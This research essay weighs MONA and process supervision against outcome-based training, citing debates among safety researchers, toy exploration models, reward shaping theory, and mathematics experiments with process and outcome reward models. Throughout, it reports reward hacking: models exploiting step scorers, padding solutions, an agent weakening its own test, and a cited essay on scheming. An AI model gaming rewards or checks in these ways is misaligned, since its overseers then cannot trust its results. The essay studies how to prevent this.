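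Shah doubted that such a weak agent would outwit its judge, and expected it to make ordinary mistakes instead. An agent booking a restaurant table might click on "Menu" because the overseer wasn't paying attention. But the overseer can see what has happened so far, and should next approve going back and then clicking on "Book". Shah thought the result might be a "somewhat inefficient agent", but not a useless one. He recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, which he considered safe, and using steps perhaps 100 times as large as a single click. He took no position on how the agent would compare with one trained on outcomes.

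His reply works because a wrong click does little harm and the mistake is obvious on the next screen. In research, a bad choice of experiment may take months to show, and by then the overseer may have approved a dozen steps that depend on it. Seeing the immediate result would still help with many steps, including the bolt email, since the overseer might learn from the supplier's answer why the question mattered. Shah was also discussing agents less capable than people, while Byrnes is most worried about agents that know much more than their overseers. Both could be right, in which case approval would hold research back more as agents improved.

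### Why laboratories have not adopted it

Kokotajlo also asked why companies weren't already using MONA if it worked. Shah, who works at Google DeepMind, declined to speculate about their reasons, but said he could suggest improvements to any leading laboratory. MONA's absence from commercial training is therefore only weak evidence that it performs badly. Shah added that MONA often lowers the measured reward, and that in January 2025 there was little serious reward hacking for it to prevent. This reason for not using it will no longer apply once reward hacking becomes serious.

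Shah returned to the subject a month later, in the comments on Open Philanthropy's *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI safety* (2025). His team had found MONA about as hard to run as ordinary reinforcement learning. He thought developers could use it in production "basically immediately", but had no reason to accept a disadvantage of unknown size while simpler methods kept their models behaving well enough. He said people usually reacted to MONA by saying it obviously wouldn't perform well.

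The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger disagreed with him about priorities. Roger thought it obvious that more myopic training would fix problems caused by long-term optimization, and he expected companies to adopt it if they ran into such problems. He doubted that the first AI systems to greatly speed up safety research would have these problems without anyone noticing. Unless the loss in performance turned out to be tiny, he would advise laboratories to spend their safety budget elsewhere, such as on using weaker models where possible.

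Shah answered with a hypothetical example. Ordinary training might teach a coding agent to leave out error checks because the program then runs faster. When the program later failed, its developers would blame the difficulty of anticipating everything and not notice that training had caused the problem. A MONA agent might never learn to leave out the checks, so its code would cause fewer bugs. MONA would then do better than ordinary training if success were measured by working programs instead of reward. Byrnes's comparison between two companies therefore depends on how they measure success.

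Byrnes still held this view in July 2025. In the comments on his essay *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), one defender of MONA argued that outcome-based training is also limited in time, because any reward covers only what the AI did over a bounded period. This was an argument about safety, but it also implies that a myopic agent with day-long steps gives up little if its rival learns only from projects that last a few days. Another commenter expected the period to grow to a year or even ten years, and had come to doubt that many AI tasks would break easily into smaller pieces. In that case, the myopic agent would fall further behind as its rivals trained on longer projects.

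In February 2025, Shah thought the biggest open question by far was how to give approval "so that the model actually performs well", and he didn't think anyone had tried to answer it. He expected that a laboratory would get a bad agent if it first turned to MONA when it was already in trouble, but would do much better if it had practiced giving approval beforehand.

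## What theory says about short-sighted agents that must explore

A small example puts numbers on what a myopic agent loses when its overseer misjudges the value of exploring.

Suppose an agent has ten steps left in a project. A safe direction yields 1 per step. A speculative direction has a 20% chance of yielding 3 per step and otherwise yields nothing, and one try reveals which. An agent that maximizes immediate reward compares 1 with an average of 0.6 and takes the safe direction. It learns nothing about the speculative direction, so it faces the same comparison at every step and finishes with 10. Trying the speculative direction first would yield 13.2 on average, because the agent would have a 20% chance of collecting 30 and an 80% chance of wasting one step and collecting 9.

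An overseer who looks ahead can correct this by approving the try. If the overseer puts the chance of success at p, trying is worth 30p + 9(1 − p), which exceeds 10 when p is above 1/21, or about 5%. The estimate can therefore be much too low and still lead to the right decision. For example, an overseer who thought the chance was 6% when it was really 20% would still approve the try.

This bar depends on the length of the project and on how soon the agent gets a verdict:

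| Steps in the project | Time to a verdict | Chance of success above which trying pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | One step | 1/21 (4.8%) |
| 30 | One step | 1/61 (1.6%) |
| 30 | Four steps without yield | 1/13 (7.7%) |
| 10 | Four steps without yield | 1/3 (33%) |

In a longer project, the agent has more time to exploit a success, so a lower chance of success is enough to justify a try. A slow verdict raises the chance needed, because the agent gives up four safe steps before it learns whether the try worked. In the 30-step project with the slow verdict, the overseer who guesses 6% would refuse a try that raises the average total from 30 to 36.4. In the ten-step project with the slow verdict, the overseer would be right to refuse, because a 20% chance is too small to justify the delay. An agent trained on outcomes would also learn to refuse that try, so rejecting a long shot is not always a loss.

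The agent optimizes myopically in all of these cases, so the difference between 10 and 13.2 comes from the overseer's foresight.

Developers could instead make up for poor foresight by letting some later rewards count, but this may take a longer horizon than they expect. In the 30-step project with the slow verdict, an agent that received no approval for future prospects would try the speculative direction only if training credited it with the rewards of at least 15 steps, including the present one. With credit for ten steps, it would be exactly as cautious as a fully myopic agent. Only optimizing over the whole project guarantees the highest reward, and a slightly longer horizon can even make things worse. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that optimizes one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that optimizes two steps ahead earns −91. The first agent does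 well because the action that looks best immediately happens to be best in the long run, while the second pursues a medium-term gain that leads to a large loss.

### What a wrong forecast costs

A myopic agent would act optimally if approval were perfect, so its loss depends on how quickly errors in approval reduce the value of its choices. Suppose that immediate reward plus approval estimates each action's long-run value to within e. The agent takes the action with the highest total. At worst, the overseer has overrated that action by e and underrated the best one by e, so the agent's choice is worth at most 2e less than the best. This holds at every step, so the agent loses at most 20e over ten steps.

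In the ten-step project, trying the speculative direction immediately is worth 13.2, and taking one more safe step before trying it is worth 12.8. The difference is only 0.4, so an overseer who underrates the try and overrates the safe step by slightly more than 0.2 each will prefer to wait. If the overseer makes the same error at the next step, the agent waits again. After eight such delays, only two steps remain and trying is no longer worthwhile. The agent has then lost the whole benefit of exploring, 3.2, through errors of little more than 0.2 each.

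The pattern of errors therefore matters as well as their size. An overseer whose errors vary at random will probably approve the try after a step or two and lose 0.4 or 0.8. An overseer with a small but constant preference for safe work may never approve it. Reviewers who always want one more preliminary result before a risky experiment would delay it indefinitely, even if each request seemed reasonable.

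If an overseer overrates every action by the same amount, the agent's choice doesn't change. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, also show that if the best action beats every inferior one by at least some margin, an agent will still choose correctly as long as the errors are smaller than half that margin. In the example, the margin is 0.4, so errors below 0.2 are safe. Farquhar and colleagues found that noisy approval could support good behavior in a gridworld, given a suitable horizon. But the bound doesn't establish how large the errors are in research. For a question like Byrnes's about the bolts, the overseer may have no idea whether the answer is worth a great deal or nothing.

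### How an agent can surpass its overseer

An overseer can help without knowing the best policy. Suppose a cautious overseer would never try the speculative direction but would switch to it if someone showed that it worked. The overseer rates each step by the reward they would expect to collect if they took over the project afterwards. After a safe step, they would collect 9. After a speculative step, they would collect 27 with probability 0.2 and 9 with probability 0.8, which averages 12.6. Adding the immediate rewards gives 10 for the safe step and 13.2 for the speculative one. The agent therefore takes the speculative step, and on average does better than the overseer would alone.

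This is an example of policy improvement, the standard result behind Farquhar and colleagues' theorem about experts. They describe MONA as a one-step improvement over the expert and imitation as a "0-step" improvement. MONA's improvement can be large, but it depends on what the expert would do next.

Suppose the verdict takes two tries, neither of which yields anything. The project is still worth starting, because the remaining eight steps average 1.4 each, or 11.2 in total. But the cautious overseer plans to return to safe work after the first try, before learning anything. They therefore value the first try at 9 and the safe step at 10, and the agent never begins. If somebody else had already made the first try, the same overseer would approve the second, valuing it at 11.2 against 9 for returning to safe work.

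An overseer who knew that the agent would carry on could count the full 11.2 when rating the first try, and would approve it. Repeated rounds of training could extend the agent's plans in this way, as the overseer learned what the agent would do after each step. But a project that needs 20 unrewarding steps might take many rounds, and the overseer would have to forecast the improved agent's results correctly in each one. If the overseer can evaluate both tries together, it would be simpler to treat them as a single step.

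### Step rewards that leave the best behavior unchanged

Process supervision without myopia has an option that costs nothing in principle. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to add rewards for intermediate steps without changing which policy is best, called potential-based reward shaping. The designer gives every situation a potential, a number for how promising it is, and rewards the agent for raising it. In the form used by Wu and colleagues, the reward for step t becomes:

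$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \beta\,\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t$$

Here r_t is the original reward, Φ_t and Φ_{t+1} are the potentials before and after the step, and β is the discount factor. The potential must be zero once the project is over.

When β is 1, the bonuses cancel when the agent adds up its rewards. Each potential counts once as a gain and once as a loss, except the potential at the start, which no action can change. In the coating project, the potential might be 0 at the start, 2 after the survey, 5 after the pilot experiment and 0 at the end. The bonuses are then 2, 3 and −5. Repeating the pilot earns nothing extra because the potential is already 5, whereas a flat bonus of 3 for every pilot would teach the agent to keep running pilots.

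Because of the cancellation, the best policy stays the same even if the designer's potentials are nonsense, although the agent may take longer to find it. A myopic agent lacks this protection because it never counts the later losses that would offset an inflated bonus. It picks the action with the highest immediate reward plus discounted potential. In general, that action is best only if the potentials correctly predict the reward the agent could go on to collect, in which case they amount to the ideal approval of the MONA theorem.

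The same step scores could therefore have no effect on an agent's performance in one kind of training and greatly reduce it in another. An overseer in the ten-step project who saw no value in knowledge might give every situation a potential of zero. An agent trained on the sum of its rewards would still learn to explore and average 13.2, while a myopic agent would get 10.

Most step scores that developers use are not differences in potential. Wu and colleagues give a more general condition for safe step rewards. In every situation, each action that maximizes the total of present and future step rewards must also be one of the best actions for the final outcome. The scores don't have to match the outcome in size, as long as they rank the right action highest. A tie for highest between a good action and a bad one breaks the condition, because an agent that maximizes the scores may take either.

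The researchers tested this by training small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to identify a hidden answer. Before answering, the model could call tools that returned uncertain evidence, with a penalty for each call. The task was small enough for the researchers to compute the best policy exactly. Models rewarded only for the outcome came closest to this policy. Models rewarded for the immediate progress from each tool call, with no credit for later progress, came closest to a rule called the knowledge gradient, which values a tool call by how much its result alone is expected to improve the final decision. When the researchers added potential-based bonuses to the outcome reward, the models stayed close to the best policy.

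The myopic models did gather information, but they undervalued queries that are useful only in combination. Suppose the right choice between two coatings depends on whether two measurements agree. The two measurements together determine the choice, but either one alone leaves the odds at 50:50, so an overseer who looks only one result ahead assigns no value to the first measurement.

Wu and colleagues then varied how much later progress counted towards an earlier call. They chose the other settings so that full credit matched the outcome. As the credit discount rose, the models' behavior shifted from the knowledge gradient towards the best policy, crossing over between 0.5 and 0.7. Once the discount reached 0.95, the step rewards met the condition in every test situation. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model given the task in words showed the same contrast between outcome and one-step rewards.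 These results are direct evidence that myopic credit changes how an agent explores, although the tasks were tiny and the researchers wrote the step rewards by hand.

A good potential can also lead a short-sighted agent to accept a temporary loss. *Myopic Search and Temporally Distant Goals* (Albert and Menon, 2020) models firms that make a series of yes-or-no decisions whose payoffs depend on one another. A firm sets a distant goal and then changes its decisions gradually, giving the goal less weight the further away it is. Impatient firms in the model could still take "stepping-stone" decisions, which reduce performance now but shorten the path to the goal. Greater impatience even made a firm more sensitive to whether a decision brought the goal closer. Impatient firms did relatively well in very complex environments if their goals were not too distant.

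An overseer could approve research steps in the same way, by asking how much closer each one brings the project to its goal. This suits projects like building a telescope, where engineers know what they are trying to build and can tell when a part is missing. It is less useful in the ten-step example, because nobody knows whether the speculative direction will produce anything useful until the agent tries it.

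### Where greedy search works well

A greedy search always takes the step with the largest expected immediate gain. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, identify a large class of problems for which this does fairly well compared with planning ahead. The main requirement is diminishing returns: the expected gain from an action never rises as the searcher takes other actions and sees their results. An extra action must also never reduce the expected total. Under these conditions, a greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best policy would achieve with the same number of actions. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more in general.

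One example is a network of sensors that may fail after installation. Each new sensor covers less new ground as the network grows, so placing each one where it will help most works well. Another example is diagnosis, where each test rules out some of the possible causes. If 16 causes are equally likely and every test can split the remaining ones in half, a greedy searcher finds the answer in four tests, which is as fast as possible.

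The diagnosis example is encouraging for process supervision because the tests produce only information, yet the searcher does well by greedily choosing whichever test eliminates the most explanations. An overseer who scored experiments by the same measure could train a myopic agent to investigate a fault efficiently without forecasting the whole project, provided the overseer could list the possible explanations.

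The speculative direction does not have diminishing returns. A second step in that direction is worth 0.6 on average before the first try and 3 after a successful one. Many discoveries work like this, since a new instrument or technique makes later experiments more valuable. Golovin and Krause prove that problems without diminishing returns can be extremely hard to solve even approximately. But *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) extends the guarantees to problems that only partly satisfy diminishing returns, with a bound that depends on how close they come to satisfying it fully.

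### Paying short-sighted agents to explore

In *Incentivizing exploration*, Frazier, Kempe and colleagues (2014) calculated how bad greedy choices can be and how much it costs to correct them. In their model, a far-sighted organizer relies on a series of selfish agents, each of whom takes the option with the highest expected immediate reward. The organizer can pay an agent to try something else. Their examples include a funding agency that wants scientists to do riskier research.

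Let b be the payments and ρ the total reward, both as fractions of what the organizer could earn by making every choice directly. With a discount factor of γ, the organizer can guarantee a reward of ρ if:

$$\sqrt{b} + \sqrt{1-\rho} > \sqrt{\gamma}$$

With no payments, the organizer can guarantee only about 1 − γ of the best possible reward. That is 20% when γ is 0.8 and 1% when γ is 0.99, so the possible loss grows as the future becomes more important. Payments worth 20% of the best possible reward raise the guarantee to 80% when γ is 0.8 and to about 70% when γ is 0.99. *Risky Business* (Concialdi, 2015), an account of the research written for the University of Southern California, gives the 80% figure.

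The worst cases resemble the ten-step project but have an endless supply of speculative directions. *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (Han, Kempe and Qiang, 2015) describes one familiar option with a steady yield and endlessly many untried ones, each with a tiny chance of a huge and permanent yield. An untried option has a slightly lower expected yield on the next step than the familiar one, so a greedy agent never tries any. A patient agent would keep trying new options until it found a good one and then stay with it.

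The payment needed for a single try is only the difference in expected immediate reward. In the ten-step project this is 1 − 0.6, so one payment of 0.4 produces an average gain of 3.2. Approval serves the same purpose in MONA and costs no money, but the overseer must know which steps deserve it. Frazier's organizer knows the odds for every option, which is much more than most research supervisors know.

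However, an organizer doesn't have to direct every choice. Frazier and colleagues analyze strategies that pay agents for far-sighted choices at some steps and leave the others, chosen at random, to the agents' own judgment. *Incentives encourage greater exploration, research finds* (Steele, 2015) reports that this random switching gives the best return on especially hard problems. An overseer with limited time might similarly do well by thinking hard about a fraction of the steps.

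Han and colleagues consider an organizer who sees results but not choices, such as a funding agency that can't tell whether a scientist's result came from an ambitious plan or from luck. They prove that payments based only on results can fail to make short-sighted agents explore at all. In their construction, two familiar options have slightly different chances of the same large payoff. Whatever the organizer pays for success or failure, one of the two is at least as attractive as the unexplored options, so the organizer has to reward the choice itself. For a short-sighted research agent, this favors an overseer who judges the decision to run an experiment over one who scores only its result.

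Greedy agents often do better in practice than these worst cases suggest. *Incentivising Exploration and Recommendations for Contextual Bandits with Payments* (2020) compared methods for problems in which the best option depends on the situation. Greedy choices without payments worked well on real data, although other methods consistently beat them on some artificial problems. Greedy choices may do well because changing situations make an agent explore by accident. A research agent that moves between projects might learn about a new material because one project happens to need it, but it would get no such help within a single long project.

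### Searching for drugs and materials

Drug discovery gives a more realistic test of greedy search. A laboratory wants to find as many active compounds as possible in a library, but has the budget to test only a limited number. The greedy strategy is to test whichever compound currently seems most likely to be active. The best strategy would consider every possible sequence of tests and results, which is impractical. With 1,000 compounds, looking just three tests ahead involves roughly 8 billion cases.

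In *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018) summarize a shortcut they had introduced the year before. For each compound, the method adds two numbers. The first is the chance that the compound is active. The second is the number of active compounds the laboratory could expect to find if, after seeing this result, it used its entire remaining budget to test the most promising candidates in a single batch.

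Suppose ten tests remain. Compound A has a 50% chance of being active but is unlike anything else in the library. Compound B has only a 20% chance, but if it is active, a large family of similar compounds will each have an 80% chance. The other compounds have a 30% chance each. A greedy search tests A. The shortcut scores A at 3.2 and B at 3.96, so it tests B. With only two tests left, the scores are 0.80 for A and 0.76 for B, so it tests A. The method explores early and becomes greedy as the budget runs out, without anyone having to specify when it should switch.

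Jiang and colleagues report that, on drug and materials data, this method typically did significantly better than earlier ones, including greedy search and search that looked two steps ahead. *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (2021), which extends the method to tests of differing accuracy, describes the original's advantage as large. *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (2024) explains that greedy search does less well here because it ignores exploratory tests that could lead to later gains.

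The two numbers in the score correspond closely to immediate reward and approval in MONA. The forecast is crude because it assumes the laboratory will spend its remaining budget all at once, which no laboratory would do, yet it produces much better choices than ignoring the future. This is good evidence that approval can be useful without being precise. But the forecast comes from a statistical model that updates its estimate for every relevant compound after each test, and an overseer judging whether to pursue a new theory has no comparable model.

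Jiang and colleagues prove that no efficient method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible result on every search problem. Their proof uses a problem in which a small set of items reveals the location of a large group of targets, but a searcher is extremely unlikely to find that set. The result applies to every practical agent, however far ahead it looks, including one trained on outcomes. A perfect planner is therefore the wrong standard for measuring how much productivity myopic training loses, because developers could not build one.

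Laboratories often test 96 or more compounds at once, which saves time but means choosing all of them before seeing any results. Jiang and colleagues also prove that in some problems the advantage of testing one at a time grows at least in proportion to the batch size divided by the logarithm of the total number of tests. An overseer who approved a fixed list of 96 experiments as one step would risk losing this advantage. If the overseer instead approved a rule for choosing the experiments, the agent could respond to each result as it arrived, and the overseer would still make only one judgment.

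## Mathematics experiments with human-labeled steps

In two early mathematics experiments, at DeepMind in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023, step-level feedback led to little or no loss of accuracy and sometimes a gain. Later experiments that trained models directly on step scores had much more mixed results.

### Grade-school word problems

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. In the most outcome-based version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and learned to imitate those that reached the right answer. In the most process-based version, it learned to imitate solutions written by people.

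The researchers measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of test problems the model got wrong. Reasoning error is the share of its correct answers that contained at least one wrong step. Human raters estimated reasoning error by reading 200 solutions from each model. At test time, each model generated 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers selected among them by majority vote, which picks the most common answer, or with the help of a reward model.

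| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Human-written solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |

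Training on final answers alone produced almost as many right answers as imitating people, and it needed only one to four tokens of human-provided text per problem instead of hundreds. But its right answers came from wrong steps much more often. The size of this difference is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. For the 12.4% figure, both raters found an error in only 2.1% of solutions, while at least one did in 22.8%.

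The paper's abstract reports a fall in reasoning error from 14.0% to 3.4%. The first figure is from an earlier model by other researchers, and the second is from the model in the last row of the table, which learned from human solutions and then from an ORM. Because the later model used both process and outcome feedback, the fall doesn't show the effect of switching from one to the other.

The ORM did so well because it had largely learned to judge steps. It was trained only on labels for whether a solution reached the right answer, yet its predictions agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time and with the answer-based labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer itself. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

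The model trained one line at a time on PRM scores is the closest of these to a myopic agent. It got 12.9% of problems wrong, against 12.7% for the model trained on ORM scores. When each model gave a single best answer instead of choosing among 96, the error rates were 34.4% and 31.2%. The short horizon could have made the model slightly worse, but the PRM also had much less data. It learned from human labels on 1,560 solutions, while the ORM learned from 96 attempts at each training problem. The PRM also relied partly on outcome data, because the researchers built it by training the ORM further.

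In early tests, a reward model also picked the best continuation after every line, instead of picking among finished solutions. This raised final-answer error by one or two percentage points. A judge who waits for the whole solution can use later lines to decide whether an early one was a good idea.

Better reasoning also made it easier to tell which answers to trust. When the researchers let a model trained on human-written solutions decline the 30% of problems on which its reward model (a PRM) was least confident, its final-answer error fell about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%. The error of the model trained only on final answers fell about threefold. The same ability would help a laboratory decide which of an agent's findings to follow up.

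### A right answer from a wrong step

One of the problems concerns a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. How many masks does he use every two days? A model trained only on final answers correctly calculated that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and answered 12, which is correct. The two kinds of label treat this solution differently:

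| Line of the solution | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks every day | Correct | Correct |
| 2 days in a day, so 6 × 2 = 12 | Correct | Incorrect |
| Final answer: 12 | Correct | Incorrect |

Outcome labeling grades every line by whether the final answer is right, so the nonsense about days gets the same credit as the sound multiplication before it. The process rule marks every line from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect, including the correct final answer.

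The mistake did no harm here, but a model can also learn a wrong method that happens to give the right answer. To count the pens in two boxes of two, adding and multiplying both give four. If the model learns to add, it will answer five for three boxes of two, instead of six.

Process labels also give more information about failures. When a ten-line solution reaches a wrong answer, an outcome label shows only that it failed, while a process label can show that the first error is in the seventh line. Lightman and colleagues think this explains most of the advantage they found for process supervision. On hard problems nearly every attempt contains an error, so a model learns very little from another label that marks only the failure.

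### Ranking solutions to competition problems

Lightman and colleagues used MATH, a harder collection of competition problems. To test the PRM trained on their 800,000 human labels, they had a language model write 1,860 solutions to each test problem, scored each solution with the PRM, and checked whether the highest-scoring one had the right answer. This procedure is called best-of-N, where N is the number of solutions.

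The PRM's choice was right for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for the majority vote. The PRM's lead grew with the number of candidate solutions. More candidates include more convincing mistakes, and the PRM was better at rejecting them. The PRM also did best on more than 200 recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition math, with 72.9% correct, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for the majority vote.

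The comparison was not quite fair. The ORM had about ten times as many training solutions, but the PRM's labelers saw mainly convincing solutions with wrong answers, which are more useful for training a reward model. Lightman and colleagues estimated that this selection made labeling about 2.6 times as data-efficient. To make a fairer comparison, they ran a smaller experiment in which every reward model was trained on the same solutions and only the labels differed. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the large PRM to label the solutions. Reward models trained on step labels still performed better at every quantity of data.

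This seems to conflict with the near tie that Uesato and colleagues found. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to scale. They argue that a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and that process supervision does better once there is enough of it. By this explanation, the tie reflects how few step labels DeepMind was able to collect. A research supervisor would find it harder to collect enough labels, because judging an experiment takes much longer than judging a line of algebra.

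Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. Byrnes predicted the opposite for very advanced agents, but the experiment does not test his prediction. The solver did not learn from the step scores, although OpenAI's announcement of the results, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), suggests that it did by describing a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". The solver wrote the same 1,860 solutions regardless of how the PRM scored them. Even if the PRM gave unusual methods low scores, the solver would have tried them as often as before, so the results could not have shown a loss of exploration.

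The PRM regularly picked out correct solutions to problems that the solver got right only a few percent of the time. This supports Lindner's view that judging an idea is easier than coming up with it, at least when each part of the idea can be checked from the written text.

### Differences from research

Uesato and colleagues' annotators had a correct solution in front of them while they looked for mistakes, an advantage that supervisors of original research lack. Without that solution, an annotator would have found it harder to tell whether an odd first line was a mistake or a clever start.

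Neither study could show whether overseers undervalue steps taken to learn something, because solving a math problem never requires a three-week measurement to find out whether the next line is true. Wrong attempts also use little computing time. A solver that writes 1,860 solutions can fail 1,859 times and still succeed if a good judge finds the remaining one, but few laboratories could run an experiment 1,860 ways and keep the best.

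The scoring rule might also discourage dead ends. Because Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities, a solver may get a low score for an otherwise perfect solution if it tries a substitution that fails and then starts again. This hardly mattered for ranking, since the other candidates probably included a tidier solution. It would matter more in training, where a solver might learn never to try a substitution that could fail.

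Uesato and colleagues expected process and outcome feedback to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere. In other fields, bad behavior can help produce a good result, as when an agent weakens its own rust test. Math experiments may therefore understate how many false results, and how many discoveries, process supervision would prevent. The researchers recommended outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists and process feedback otherwise. Their example of a task suited to outcome feedback was chip design, where a program can optimize a layout for power use and area, but judging the program's individual decisions takes detailed expert knowledge.

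### DeepSeek's return to final answers

The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried step rewards in *DeepSeekMath* but left them out when it trained its best-known model a year later. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason without human-written reasoning to imitate. R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions to each question, and a program rewarded each one for a correct answer and for following a simple format. The model's accuracy on the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

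R1-Zero's solutions grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and try alternative methods. In one example, it squares both sides of an equation twice, then stops and reconsiders the problem from the beginning. DeepSeek had suspected that human-defined patterns of reasoning would limit what a model explored. R1-Zero learned to backtrack without anyone judging its individual steps, which is consistent with this suspicion. But DeepSeek did not report an equally large run with step rewards, so the result shows only that a model can learn these habits without such rewards.

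DeepSeek listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts and gave three reasons for abandoning them. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and people cannot label enough steps by hand. Third, a model trained against a PRM inevitably learns to exploit it, so the PRM has to be retrained, which takes more resources. DeepSeek agreed with Lightman and colleagues that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but found the benefit in large-scale training too small to justify the extra computation. It added that its failures did not prove the approach unworkable.

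The complaint about exploitation also applied to ORMs, which DeepSeek avoided for reasoning tasks too. For those tasks it relied only on rules, such as comparing an answer with the known one or running a program against test cases. For tasks like writing, where no rule was available, it used a learned model of human preferences, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking. A research agent trained on outcomes would often face the same problem, because no rule can determine whether a new theory is good.

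DeepSeek's other failed attempt is closer to what MONA's overseer has to do. Inspired by AlphaGo, its researchers trained a value model to estimate how promising a partial solution was, used it to guide a search, and trained the solver on what the search found. They could not get the two models to keep improving each other. There are vastly more ways to continue a text than moves in a Go position, and the researchers found it inherently difficult to train a model that could forecast the value of a step finely enough, even though every answer could be checked.

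### Training on step scores

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) later compared step and outcome rewards for training the solver, using a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K. The model reached 63.7% accuracy with rewards for correct steps and 53.8% with rewards for the final answer. A mixture with 90% of the weight on steps reached 61.1%, while one with only 10% on steps reached 49.3%, which was worse than rewarding final answers alone. The researchers ran each version once, so the smaller differences could be chance.

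The step reward was the fraction of steps whose calculations matched a reference solution. This would penalize a valid but unfamiliar solution, and research problems have no reference solution to match. On a sample of 45 problems, 22% of the solutions from the model trained only on steps were logically well formed, compared with 40% for outcome training and 60% for the 90% mixture. The step-trained model's solutions tended to include unnecessary calculations and contradictions. These results conflict with the abstract's claim that step rewards also made the reasoning more valid.

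Larger models have had more trouble when a PRM supplies the reward. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on an ordinary PRM's scores collapsed in fewer than 50 rounds, and a smaller one after several hundred. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), a model trained on step scores almost stopped putting its final answer in the box that the checking program reads, and accuracy fell to 4.3%. Adding a reward for the right answer did not help. When the researchers used the same PRM only to estimate how well the model was likely to do from each point, and rewarded the final answer relative to that estimate, the model performed no better or worse than with outcome rewards alone.

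These collapses are weak evidence about myopic training. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* uses a method from *DeepSeekMath* that counts later scores toward the credit for earlier lines, so a model can raise that credit by adding more lines that score well. A myopic model can't gain this way, though it could still learn to write a safe, empty line every time. The myopic version that Uesato and colleagues trained did not collapse, but it had little opportunity to, because they trained it for at most five rounds and kept the version with the lowest final-answer error.

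*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The ordinary PRM did worse than a final-answer check on all six tests, and the model trained with it began writing long, repetitive solutions that scored highly. The paper's own reward did better than both. It penalizes each step according to the estimated probability that the step made the right answer unreachable, given that the solution was still on track before it. A step with no such risk gets zero, so padding a solution doesn't raise its score, while a step with a 50% risk gets log 0.5, or about −0.69.

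| Reward (accuracy, %) | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | Olympiad-Bench | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 71.6 | 36.3 | 32.5 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 57.5 | 36.9 |
| Final answer | 76.2 | 38.6 | 38.0 | 16.6 | 30.0 | 62.5 | 43.7 |
| Step reward tied to the outcome | 77.8 | 40.0 | 39.3 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 67.5 | 48.5 |
| Both of the last two | 80.4 | 43.0 | 42.1 | 26.6 | 33.3 | 72.5 | 49.7 |

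Each AIME has only 30 problems, so the 13-point difference in 2024 comes from four problems. The pattern across the tests is more convincing. The successful reward is a form of the potential-based shaping described by Ng, Harada and Russell, with the logarithm of the estimated chance of success as the potential. The reward's definition of a mistake would also suit research better than counting every failed attempt as an error. A coating that peels off does not put success out of reach, so an overseer using this definition would have no reason to penalize the trial. But the reward model learned its estimates from solutions with known answers and automatically computed step labels.

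*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by another method. Step scores taken at face value can favor fluent solutions that are wrong. They work better for comparing solutions with the same outcome, because good style then cannot make up for a wrong answer.

The quality of the judge matters at least as much as how often it gives feedback. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a solver trained with a PRM that wrote out its reasoning before scoring each step averaged 41.1% accuracy, compared with 38% for a solver trained with a check against the true answers. With a PRM that scored steps without written reasoning, accuracy was 34.0%, about the same as with an ORM (33.5%). For a myopic research agent, these results favor fewer, more careful judgments over a quick score for every action.

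Judging steps need not narrow a model's exploration, as one experiment outside mathematics shows. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports on training an agent to analyze data. With outcome rewards alone, the agent's choices became much less varied, and its reward stopped rising after 200 rounds. With process rewards included, its choices stayed more varied and it continued to improve. It also became more likely to solve a problem at least once in three attempts, while the agent trained on outcomes alone did not. This variety is useful, but it doesn't show that the agent would find methods its judge would underrate.

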